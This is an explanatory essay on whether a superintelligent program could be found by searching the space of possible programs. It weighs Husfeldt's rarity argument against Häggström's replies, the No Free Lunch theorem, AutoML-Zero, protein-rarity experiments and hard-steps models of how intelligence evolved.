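Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to think that a computer could find the superintelligent program by trying every possible program in turn. People outside computer science may believe this because computers are good at dull, repetitive work. They may assume that the search must eventually succeed, whether it takes years, generations or geological ages. Husfeldt demonstrates the fallacy with the 23 symbols of the "Hello, world!" program.

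Suppose that a computer has examined a billion programs every second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is:

10^9 × 3.16 × 10^7 × 1.4 × 10^10 ≈ 4.4 × 10^26 programs

With Lisp's 128 characters, there are 128^13, or about 2.5 × 10^27, programs of length 13. The computer would have finished all the programs of length 12, which is long enough for `(print "Hell`, and would be about a sixth of the way through those of length 13.

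| Length | Number of programs | One computer | A million computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | 72 seconds |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 13 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 78 billion years | 78,000 years |
| 16 | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^17 years | 160 billion years |
| 23 | 2.9 × 10^48 | 9.3 × 10^31 years | 9.3 × 10^25 years |

Even a million computers would have got only partway through length 16 since the Big Bang.

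Husfeldt says the universe doesn't have the resources to search for even very simple programs, because either the stars go out or we run out of protons to build computers with. For "Hello, world!" this is an exaggeration. Trying every program of length 23 in 14 billion years would take about 7 × 10^21 of these computers. If each weighed a kilogram, together they would weigh about a tenth as much as the Moon. The search would be wildly impractical, but there are enough protons to build the computers.

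He is right about programs that are only slightly longer. The mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated a maximum speed at which any physical system can compute. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* (2015) describes a threshold based on his work, 10^93 bits, for a computer on the scale of the Earth. If such a computer could check a whole program for every bit it processed, which is a very generous assumption, it could check every program of up to 44 characters. Going from the Earth to the known universe adds less than 30 to the exponent, which raises the limit to at most 58 characters, and a single line of ordinary code can be longer than that.

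Even a billion programs a second is an optimistic rate, because it allows the computer only one operation per program. In a real search, the computer would have to run each program and decide whether it was the right one. That's easy if the program is supposed to print a greeting, but it's unclear how the computer would recognise a superintelligence. It would also have to decide when to give up on each program, because some never stop running. Good expected his baby Newton to need an education, and without one it would probably fail a short test.

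As Häggström notes, the library presumably holds a Vast number of superintelligent programs, but their share of the volumes is still Vanishing, and that share determines the chance of finding one by picking volumes at random. A commenter on his post suggested that the core of a superintelligence might be "a rather short program". Mathematicians assume that anyone can in principle follow any proof, and the commenter thought that this universality of reasoning might need little code, to which programmers could add further layers. Even if that is right, a program of 1,000 characters would be short, and there are about 10^2107 strings of that length. Changing the programming language doesn't help either, because inventing a language in which a single character starts a superintelligence would require already having the superintelligence.

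### The path that nature took

Given these numbers, exhaustive search won't find a superintelligence unless one fits into a few dozen characters. Häggström's reply centres on the fact that exhaustive search won't find a web browser either, yet people have written many. To conclude that nobody will find a superintelligence, Husfeldt needs to add that no other kind of search will work. This is a conjecture, and he doesn't present it as anything more.

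Husfeldt himself raises the obvious counterexample, the human brain, a monster that nature found through hundreds of millions of years of mutation and selection. In *The Monster in the Library of Turing*, his own English version of the essay, which Häggström quotes at length, he writes that nature must have followed "some sensible set of stepwise refinements". So there is a gradient, at least up to Einstein's level of intelligence, but Husfeldt says we don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. In a footnote, he considers evolving intelligence in simulated environments that reward it, but objects that engineers would then have to simulate whole environments, including the brains in them, instead of just brains.

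Husfeldt says AI researchers in the 1960s may have thought they had found another path. They were writing programs that reasoned with symbols according to rules, and if that was the right path, the field has since left it. By 2015 it had turned to statistical methods such as machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. In the English version, he says this newer approach "strikes me as an unlikely pathway".

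He gives little argument for this judgement beyond remarking that such methods don't aim to build models of cognition. A commenter under Häggström's post objected that researchers were switching to machine learning because it worked better. Another agreed that it did, but said it was still far from AI. Both were right in 2015. The remark about cognitive models is weak because natural selection didn't aim to build them either.

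Husfeldt also has a more general reason for pessimism. For many computational problems that look easy, nobody knows a better method than exhaustive search, so he is suspicious of anyone who assumes that a new problem will be easy. In the discussion under Häggström's post, he says that he enjoys estimating what it would take to simulate a brain, but that whenever he starts, he asks himself "why should that be easy?"

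Husfeldt also distrusts extrapolation. People today have seen more of the library than their grandparents had, so they imagine they will soon have mapped all of it. He compares them to someone who reasons that because we have explored the Moon and will soon explore Mars, we must be about to meet aliens. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats progress in AI as proof that superintelligence is near, since we can't tell from past progress how much further there is to go.

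But if nobody has labelled the shelves, as Husfeldt puts it, then nobody can tell that the superintelligent program is far away. Bostrom starts from much the same ignorance when he imagines researchers lost in a jungle, a few steps from their goal without knowing it. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because we don't know whether any aliens are within reach, whereas Husfeldt has already granted that a blind process found human intelligence.

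### Discovery and luck

An older objection to the intelligence explosion says that great discoveries depend on luck. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after mould got into one of his dishes of bacteria. Being more intelligent wouldn't have made the mould arrive sooner. If progress in AI depends on accidents like this, a more intelligent machine won't make the next discovery any faster than people would.

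Suppose every attempt at a discovery has a one in a thousand chance of success, no matter who makes it. A scientist who makes one attempt a day will wait nearly three years on average. A machine that makes a thousand attempts a day will wait about a day, even though it is no better at choosing what to try. If the discovery then makes the machine faster, the next wait is shorter. So an explosion is possible even when every discovery is pure luck, as long as attempts are quick and the chance of success doesn't fall too quickly. Luck would be a serious obstacle if each attempt took a fixed amount of time, as growing bacteria does.

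A Vanishing chance would also be a serious obstacle, because even the fastest machine could never make enough attempts. The objection from luck would then be much the same as Husfeldt's, since drawing volumes at random is no quicker than trying them in order.

Still, discovery seems to take more than luck. Fleming had to know enough about bacteria to see why the dish was interesting. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, which would be strange coincidences if only chance had guided them. Husfeldt can accept that intelligence speeds up most searches and still doubt that anyone knows how to direct this one.

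### Taking Bostrom seriously anyway

Husfeldt says that if he is right, there is nothing to worry about, and we might as well worry about overpopulation on Venus. He thinks his reasons have a firmer basis in what we know about computation than Bostrom's extrapolations do. But he backs away from dismissing the worry because, if Bostrom is right, humanity may soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research agenda. Husfeldt likens this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the consequences of being wrong would be so bad.

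On its own this is a poor reason, because it applies to any sufficiently terrible threat, however far-fetched. Husfeldt's better reason is that much of the research would be useful even if nobody ever found a superintelligence. Algorithms already choose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their potential spouses, so it would help to state human values precisely enough for a program to follow. Computer scientists have long tried to prove that programs do what their programmers intended, which is very hard even for short pieces of code. Others study how to design incentives so that self-interested agents behave well. Husfeldt isn't sure that superintelligence will become a respectable topic in any of these fields, and suspects that this may depend on funding.

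He also wondered what would happen if the public came to see general AI (AI that isn't confined to narrow tasks) as a threat. Researchers might then have to move it from the "Goals" section of their grant applications to "Ethical considerations". Four years later, he spoke to Arildsen (2019) for *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?"), an article from the IT University of Copenhagen, and was still asking whether a funding body should reject a project because it might be a first step towards general AI. He thought that catastrophes with runaway machines were still a long way off, although the potential for one now existed for the first time in history, and he was more worried about surveillance.

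In the same interview Husfeldt described how researchers had misjudged which problems were hard. In 1950 they thought that chess was a good test of intelligence and that recognising faces was trivial. Building a chess computer turned out to be much easier than building a machine that could recognise faces as well as a one-year-old. Husfeldt used this to explain why general AI was taking so long. The misjudgment is also a reason to be careful with any intuition about how hard an unsolved problem is, including his own.

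In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he spoke at a conference on AI and education. *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), a report on the conference by the Danish national encyclopedia, lex.dk, summarises his talk. He said that language models could gather and synthesise knowledge, and that they met universities' requirements for reflection, analysis, creativity and even wit. He expected AI assistants to make good programmers much more productive, while weaker programmers would never be better than the assistant. These systems came from machine learning, which he had thought unlikely to lead to superintelligence. But they weren't superintelligent, and the summary doesn't mention the Library of Turing, so his talk wasn't a retraction.

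## Does rarity make a program unfindable?

In his blog post *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström replies to Husfeldt that rarity defeats a search only if the library of possible programs has no structure. Without structure, no search could do better than trying the programs one by one. But then nobody could write a useful program of any kind, and people do.

Häggström pictures the library as a landscape in which better programs stand on higher ground. One way to search it is to imitate natural selection and take small steps uphill. People can also use their own intelligence to make "clever macro-moves", which natural selection can't do. Häggström thinks there is a good chance that somebody will create a superintelligence before the end of the century, but he attributes his disagreement with Husfeldt to a difference of intuition and doesn't claim to have proved him wrong.

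Häggström thinks better of Husfeldt than of most critics of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) answers several of these critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher John Searle. He writes that Husfeldt neither attacks straw men nor commits any obvious fallacy. He contrasts him with William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, who used a similar argument from rarity to conclude that evolution by natural selection is impossible. Dembski's argument works only if the search space has no structure, and Häggström accuses him of hiding this assumption behind mathematics. Husfeldt openly grants that the space has structure and doubts only that people can follow it to a superintelligence.

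### The No Free Lunch theorem

Dembski relied on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, explains it as follows. Take a finite set *V* of candidates and a finite set *S* of possible scores. An objective function gives each candidate a score, and there are |*S*|^|*V*| different objective functions, where |*V*| is the number of candidates and |*S*| the number of scores. A search method picks a candidate, sees its score, uses that to pick the next candidate, and so on, without ever picking the same one twice. Now choose a number of steps, and any event that depends only on the scores seen by then, such as finding at least one score above a certain level. The theorem is:

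Averaged over all |*S*|^|*V*| objective functions, the probability of the event is the same for every search method.

So on average, the cleverest method is no quicker to find a good candidate than one that picks blindly.

If there are three programs, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, there are eight possible objective functions, few enough to check by hand. One searcher tries A and then B. Another tries A and, if it fails, tries C. The first finds a working program in six of the eight cases, missing only the two in which A and B both fail. The second also succeeds in six.

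Now suppose that A and B are nearly identical, so that either both work or both fail. Only four cases are left. Trying A and then B succeeds in two of them, because B never works when A has failed. Trying A and then C succeeds in three. A searcher who knows that A and B are alike can therefore do better by trying C second. The theorem doesn't apply here because it averages over all eight cases.

The proof is short. Averaging over every objective function is equivalent to choosing each candidate's score by a separate roll of a fair |*S*|-sided die. The searcher can then learn nothing about the other scores from those already seen, so it makes no difference where the searcher looks next. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where any order of turning over the cards is as good as any other.

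Häggström says that in almost every practical problem, people have at least a rough idea of how quality varies from one candidate to another, and they can design a search method that uses it.

### Dembski's argument against evolution

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and there are around 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences of up to that length. Häggström thinks it reasonably safe to say that between one in 10^1,000 and one in 10^1,000,000,000 of them would produce a large, complex creature. He agrees with Dembski that drawing sequences at random would never find such a sequence.

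In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski argued that because natural selection can't be expected to do better than a blind search, the theorem then rules it out too. He allowed an exception if the fitness landscape, the function that gives each DNA sequence the fitness of the resulting organism, happens to suit natural selection. But he argued that an intelligent designer must in that case have arranged the landscape.

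Häggström replies that the theorem would apply only to a landscape nothing like the real one. If all objective functions were equally likely, the fitness of one DNA sequence would be unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, and human DNA mutates often enough that everybody would be dead. In reality, most single-letter changes have no detectable effect on fitness. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls *clustering*. He credits essentially the same argument to Richard Wein's *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates* (2002), published on the TalkOrigins website.

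Clustering doesn't require a designer, because similar causes usually have similar effects. For example, most human DNA codes for nothing, so changing a letter there usually does no harm.

The theorem's average covers every landscape, including the clustered ones, but giving them all equal weight leaves almost no weight for clustering. A defender of Dembski could argue that equal weight is the fairest choice when nobody knows the true landscape, but it is itself a strong assumption. Häggström's *How objective is objective Bayesianism* gives the example of a black-and-white image a million pixels wide and a million high. There are 2^(10^12) such images. Someone who thinks them all equally likely is in effect treating each pixel as a coin toss, and must be almost certain that the image will look evenly grey. Even if three quarters of it turn out to be solid black, she must still be almost certain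 that the last quarter is grey, because the uniform distribution commits her to believing that the pixels seen so far reveal nothing about the rest.

According to a notice on the blog The Panda's Thumb (2007), Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks tried to refute Häggström, who answered them in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) still maintain that any search technique will work, on average, as well as a blind one. The paper's introduction limits this claim to searches "without prior information" about the target or the space, and people who write programs have plenty of prior information.

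Even if Dembski were right about evolution, his argument wouldn't count against AI research, because he thinks complex creatures need an intelligent designer, and AI researchers are intelligent designers. They also choose the programming language and the tests, so they can partly shape the landscape they are searching.

### The 23-symbol program again

Husfeldt's "Hello, world!" program shows how much structure can help a search. With 128 possible characters in each of 23 positions, a blind search has 128^23 = 2^161 candidates. If the searcher learns after each try which positions are correct, as a thief might from the clicks of a lock, the search takes at most 23 × 128 = 2,944 tries.

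Somebody can say which positions are correct only if they already know the program. If they already knew a superintelligent program, they wouldn't need to search for it. So the example proves little unless weaker feedback also works.

Much weaker feedback does work. Suppose a judge compares two candidates and reports only which is closer to the target, or that they are equally close. The searcher can try two characters in the first position, keep the better one, compare it with the next character, and continue until it has tried them all. Repeating this for every position takes 127 comparisons per position, or 2,921 altogether. The judge doesn't have to be reliable. If it picks the closer candidate only 60 per cent of the time, the searcher can repeat each comparison 630 times and go with the majority. It will then find the program with a probability above 99 per cent, using fewer than two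 million comparisons.

But this judge still needs the target text to tell which candidate is closer. A more realistic judge would have a description of what the program should do, but not its text. It could run each candidate and check how much of the greeting appears on the screen, counting from the first letter. Candidates that print nothing give it nothing to compare, so the searcher has to guess without feedback until a candidate prints the first letter. The program `(print "H")` does this in 11 characters, and a million of the computers in Husfeldt's example could try every string of that length in under five years. The searcher can then insert one character at a time, trying all 128 in every possible place, and keep any change that makes the correct part of the greeting longer. Completing the greeting this way takes at most 26,880 more tries. Without feedback, the same computers would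 need 9.3 × 10^25 years to try every string as long as the full program.

The search succeeds because working programs in the library cluster around this one. More than half of the possible one-character mistakes still give a working program that prints the greeting with one wrong letter. Most of the others break the program because they fall in the word `print` or in the punctuation.

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would output, so the judge would need a test that doesn't depend on knowing the answers in advance. This is easy for chess, because two programs can play each other and even a judge that plays badly can see who wins. A test of general intelligence would have to cover far more. It would also have to detect small improvements, because if every candidate failed, the search would be no better than a blind one.

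### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) measured how much such feedback helps when good programs are rare. In *AutoML-Zero*, they searched for programs that learn from examples, built from simple mathematical operations mostly taught in high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list by a number. Each program had one part that set up its memory, a second that made predictions, and a third that changed the memory after it was given the right answer.

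One experiment compared random search with an evolutionary method. Random search writes every instruction at random and keeps the best program it finds. The evolutionary method keeps a population of programs. It repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the best of them, usually makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program from the population. It measures how well each program predicts but has no information about which instructions are correct.

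One of the simplest tasks was linear regression, which required a program to learn a weighted sum of eight numbers. Real and colleagues counted a program as acceptable if it made smaller errors than a standard hand-written program. Only about one random program in 10^7 was acceptable. The evolutionary method was five times as efficient as random search, even though Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary run. They repeated the comparison on three other kinds of task and found that evolution's advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12.

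They then replaced the linear data with data from a small neural network. Random search no longer found anything, but the evolutionary method found a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by gradient descent, although nobody had given it either.

In these comparisons, the researchers had made the search easier by fixing the length of the programs and allowing only operations that a known solution needed. They dropped those restrictions and started with empty programs in a later experiment on telling apart two kinds of small photograph. The prediction and learning parts of each program could each choose from 58 operations. For programs of the maximum length, the choice of operations alone gives more than 10^130 possibilities, though many of these programs do the same thing. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores. At the reported speeds, these could try roughly 10^13 programs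 in five days, a negligible share of the total.

In 13 of 20 runs, the search still produced a program that beat a simple hand-designed neural network on new pairs of categories. After the researchers tuned its numerical settings, the best program classified 84.06 per cent of full-size images correctly, compared with 82.22 per cent for the hand-designed network with similar tuning and 77.65 per cent for a simpler linear method. The researchers attribute the success to stepping stones, meaning partial improvements that the evolutionary method can keep and build on, whereas random search starts again with every program.

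This is good evidence for Häggström's claim that rarity alone doesn't make a search fail. But the result was modest even by the standards of 2020. The program was slightly better than a very simple network, and the search couldn't express some techniques that the best image recognisers relied on. The researchers had also chosen the three-part layout and a task with a clear score. A superintelligent program is presumably much rarer than one in 10^12, and AutoML-Zero doesn't show whether there are stepping stones on the way to it.

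### Proteins in a test tube

Biologists can measure rarity the same way. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of length 100. All the proteins on Earth have only about 10^15 different sequences, according to *CoLiDe*, a paper on designing collections of proteins for experiments.

In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made a huge collection of random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and searched it for any that stuck to ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* (2024) cites their experiment as evidence that such proteins are rare. Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, gives the rarity they found as roughly one in 10^12.

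One in 10^12 is rare, but it's nowhere near Vanishing in Dennett's sense. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* reports that biologists can make collections of up to 10^13 different random proteins. A single collection could therefore contain several that work. Biologists then select the working proteins, copy them, and repeat until they dominate the collection.

Working molecules are far more common than any particular sequence because many sequences can do the same job. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* makes this point about ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. Only some of the letters in a ribozyme have to be exactly right, so some kinds turn up about once in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences, and a typical experiment starts with around 10^15. The same applies to programs. Husfeldt's arithmetic is about finding one exact string,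 but countless different strings would work as a web browser.

Some functions turn up in even smaller collections. *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival* (2023) describes a search through about 10^8 short random genes, which found one that helps the bacterium *E. coli* survive a toxin. *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* (2025) reports that a collection of similar size yielded genes that protect *E. coli* against a virus.

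Miller, who works at the Biologic Institute, an organisation in the intelligent design movement, objects that random collections yield only proteins with very simple abilities. Sticking to ATP is much easier than carrying out a reaction with several steps, which requires many parts of the protein to be in exactly the right place. To estimate how rare proteins with more complex abilities are, researchers change more and more of a natural protein until it stops working. Miller says such studies consistently find that natural proteins are extremely rare.

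The estimated rarity of working proteins depends heavily on the assumptions. Miller estimates how many random trials it would take to get close enough to a natural protein for working sequences to be findable. For a protein of 100 amino acids, his formula gives about 3 × 10^51 trials if up to a third of the DNA letters may differ from the natural gene, but about 10^20 if up to half may differ. He estimates that at most about 10^38 different gene variants have existed in the history of life, so the search is hopeless under the first assumption and easy under the second.

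Miller's objection to the simple experiments is fair and applies to AI too, since a program that passes an easy test may be vastly more common than a superintelligent one. But his formulas describe a search with no guidance until it gets close to the target. He says that rarity estimates help show how strongly working sequences must cluster for evolution to get from one protein to another. The main issue is therefore the path between proteins, as it was in Häggström's answer to Dembski. In *counting arguments and ai*, the blogger segyges gives the example of opsins, the proteins that let the eye detect light. A random sequence is very unlikely to be an opsin that detects green light, but it's fairly easy to get one by modifying an opsin that detects red.

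### Local peaks

A search that only goes uphill can get stuck. Häggström describes a hiker who always takes the steepest way up and ends on a modest hill, never noticing the huge mountain further away. The hiker stays on this *local peak*, as mathematicians call it, because every step from it leads down. In a footnote to his paper on Dembski, Häggström adds that clustering doesn't guarantee that natural selection can climb the high mountains.

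A similar local peak appeared in AutoML-Zero. When Real and colleagues tested programs on a single task, the winning program had the right numbers for that task written into its code. It scored well without learning anything, and making those numbers more accurate would never have enabled it to learn. The researchers removed this local peak by testing programs on as many as 100 tasks at once. Stored numbers no longer worked, and the search found code that could learn.

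A search can also get past one by occasionally accepting a step downhill or making a long jump. Programmers can change the language too. In AutoML-Zero, the search had to discover each layer of a neural network separately, and its designers suggest that adding loops to the language would make deeper networks easier to find.

Long jumps are a form of blind search, so they soon take too much time to be practical. Say the next improvement requires changing several characters together, and the searcher knows which positions to change but gets no feedback until every character is right. A million of the computers in Husfeldt's example could get ten characters right in two weeks, but 13 would take them 78,000 years. The widest gap on the path therefore matters much more than the length of the finished program. A search could write a million-character program if no improvement needed more than a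 few new characters at once. But a single gap of 20 characters could stop it permanently, unless somebody understood enough to work out what belonged there.

Husfeldt can accept all of this and still doubt that anyone will find a superintelligence. Useful programs show that gradual improvement is possible in the parts of the library people have already explored, and the evolution of the human brain shows that it is possible to get at least as far as human intelligence. Neither rules out a wide gap just above that level. Häggström's clever macro-moves might cross the gap, but only if whoever makes them has some idea of where the better programs are.

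## What does the evolution of the human brain show?

Husfeldt grants that nature has already found one monster in his library, the human brain. People who expect human-level AI often treat this as their best evidence. They argue that evolution found human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to find it too.

### The argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing this way by 1976. He compared AI with flight: birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. He thought that the intelligence of animals "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote. They also give Chalmers's version, which is roughly:

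1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably build human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably build human-level AI before long.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise, but the second needs a reason to think that engineers can do what evolution did. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of creating intelligence. Evolution makes random changes to what already exists, whereas people have theories and can plan. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are all relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations, so the bound depends on the assumption that intelligent search makes up for this.

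Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments here. The first, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, is that intelligence can't be a very hard problem, since blind evolution solved it, and so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This directly answers Husfeldt, because it implies that a search of the library can reach a human-level program in a reasonable time. But it assumes that engineers are good at solving problems of this kind, and evolution is no evidence for that. Someone optimistic enough about engineers could reach the same conclusion without mentioning evolution.

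The other argument, from evolutionary algorithms, is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. This requires much less cleverness but far more computing power.

Both arguments also assume that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. This doesn't follow from the fact that evolution produced it.

### Why we would see intelligence anyway

Bats and dolphins have sonar, so sonar probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for human-level intelligence because, however rare it is, everyone who wonders about it will find that it evolved on their own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only observers who exist can look at the evidence.

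Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. There might be a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Or there might be no such path, so that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, by extraordinary luck. We would see a planet with intelligent life either way.

Husfeldt may have conceded too much when he inferred from Einstein's brain that nature had a gradient to follow. If there are enough planets, evolution on a few of them will jump even very wide gaps by chance, and we could be living on one of those.

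How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question about probability. Suppose that intelligence evolves either on one living planet in ten or on one in a trillion, and that we start out thinking these equally likely. Suppose also that there are 10^22 living planets, a made-up number. Someone who treated Earth as a planet picked at random would conclude that the first hypothesis was 100 billion times as likely as the second, because it gave Earth a 1 in 10 chance of producing us and the second gave it a 1 in 10^12 chance.

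The *self-sampling assumption* is that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as the members of evolved civilisations. There are about 10^21 civilisations on the first hypothesis and 10^10 on the second. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so both predict our observation equally well and the odds stay at one to one.

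This result holds only if there are many planets. If there were only a billion, the chance that any civilisation existed would be one in a thousand under the second hypothesis, and our existence would favour the first by about a thousand to one.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. With 10^22 planets, there are 100 billion times as many civilisations on the first hypothesis, so it becomes 100 billion times as likely, just as it would if Earth had been chosen at random from all the planets. Shulman compares this to a radio show that flips a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. A critic can reply that you were in the phone book before the coin was tossed, whereas there is no list of people waiting to exist.

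The self-indication assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom consider the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000. They point out that even if all our other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. A believer who gave even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us would also have to become certain that there were. A commenter on *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an online discussion of the paper, thought this last result was a reason to be careful with infinity, not a fault in the assumption. That may be right, but it's still uncomfortable to settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

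### Octopuses and crows

On the self-sampling assumption, the details of evolution matter. Any step that was necessary for human intelligence must have happened at least once among our ancestors, however improbable it was. But it need not have happened twice, or in animals we aren't descended from, so when it did, that is evidence that it wasn't very hard.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years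 ago, also use tools.

Evolution got from a worm to a fairly clever animal several times on one planet, which suggests there was no very wide gap along the way. But Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution. One is that these animals may think in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as improving a chess program's chess can't turn it into a scientist.

Another worry is that the worm may have been lucky. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use opsins, proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. The worm might similarly have had some obscure, extremely improbable feature that made good brains easy to evolve later. Nervous systems like ours also evolved before the lines split, so we can't learn from octopuses how hard it was to evolve a neuron. This problem is less serious for AI than for biology, since engineers can study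 neurons that already exist.

Evolution has covered the distance from a crow's intelligence to a human's only once. That may be because it's very hard. But the first species to develop technology takes over the planet, and humans have driven many other animals extinct, so we might be alone even if it's easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) write in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that anthropologists struggle to find any single uniquely human trait that explains our talent for technology. Tool use, problem-solving and learned traditions all exist in other species to a lesser degree. Neanderthals may have been about as intelligent as we are, and researchers still disagree about whether modern humans wiped them out. But they were such close relatives of ours that they barely count as a second case.

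### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that evolution's slowness is a sign that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably be habitable for roughly another billion.

Nobody knows how long intelligence would take to evolve on a typical planet that stayed habitable forever. If it took 100 million years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter assumed that evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence took about as long to evolve as planets stay habitable. The remaining possibility is that it takes much longer than that. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do often produce it only after much of their habitable period has passed.

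Carter traced the delay to a few *hard steps*. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defined a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life might be one, and the origin of complex cells another.

Hanson used locks to explain how such steps behave. Someone has an hour to open five locks by blind trial, and we hear about it only if he succeeds. On average, the easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour to open and the hardest takes 100 hours. In the successful attempts, the easy locks open quickly as usual, but the hard ones all take about the same time, typically 15 or 20 minutes. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about that long, because any attempt in which it took more than an hour failed.

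The mathematics is fairly simple. If a step has the same tiny chance of happening every year, and we know that it did happen, then it is about equally likely to have happened in any year. So *n* hard steps that have to happen in order are like *n* dates picked at random from the habitable period and then sorted. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of step number *m* as:

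*t*ₘ = *m* × *t*ₕ / (*n* + 1)

Here *t*ₕ is the length of the habitable period. The chance that all *n* dates fall within the first 80 per cent of it is 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period, so we can calculate how surprising it would be for them to appear that early, given different numbers of steps.

| Hard steps | Expected position of the last one | Chance that it comes as early as humans did |
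|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | about 1% |
| 100 | 99% | about 1 in 5 billion |

The evidence fits a handful of hard steps well but doesn't fit a hundred at all. Hard steps should be spread out over billions of years. If there were five and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that another fell within the previous six million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there has probably been at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

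This is good news for AI researchers, because it counts against the idea that human intelligence required a long series of lucky breaks in the design of brains. But it doesn't rule out a single gap that nobody can cross, which is all Husfeldt's objection needs. We can't tell from the dates whether a hard step would normally take ten billion years or 10^100 years, for the same reason that we can't tell the hard locks apart.

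The model also assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken it. It also can't reveal dead ends. If most planets quickly evolve a type of brain that can never be developed very far, and that type crowds out its rivals, intelligence could be extremely rare without any delay on the planets where it does appear.

### Were there any hard steps?

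Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. They suggest that humans arrived late because Earth couldn't have supported us earlier. Animals like us need a lot of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up. On this view, each major development happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. The step might have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting groups dying out. For example, more than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants absorbed bacteria that became the parts of their cells that carry out photosynthesis. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three known species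 descend from that event, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. In other cases, the first species to take a step may have occupied the available niche so thoroughly that no other species had the opportunity to take it. The researchers claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

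In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied to a pre-publication version of their paper. He accepts that any one of these developments might have been waiting for the right environment. But the gaps between them are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, which he thinks would otherwise be coincidences. He adds that if intelligence is common, something else must explain why we see no sign of aliens. This is a fair challenge, though people who search for aliens might answer that they have hardly started looking.

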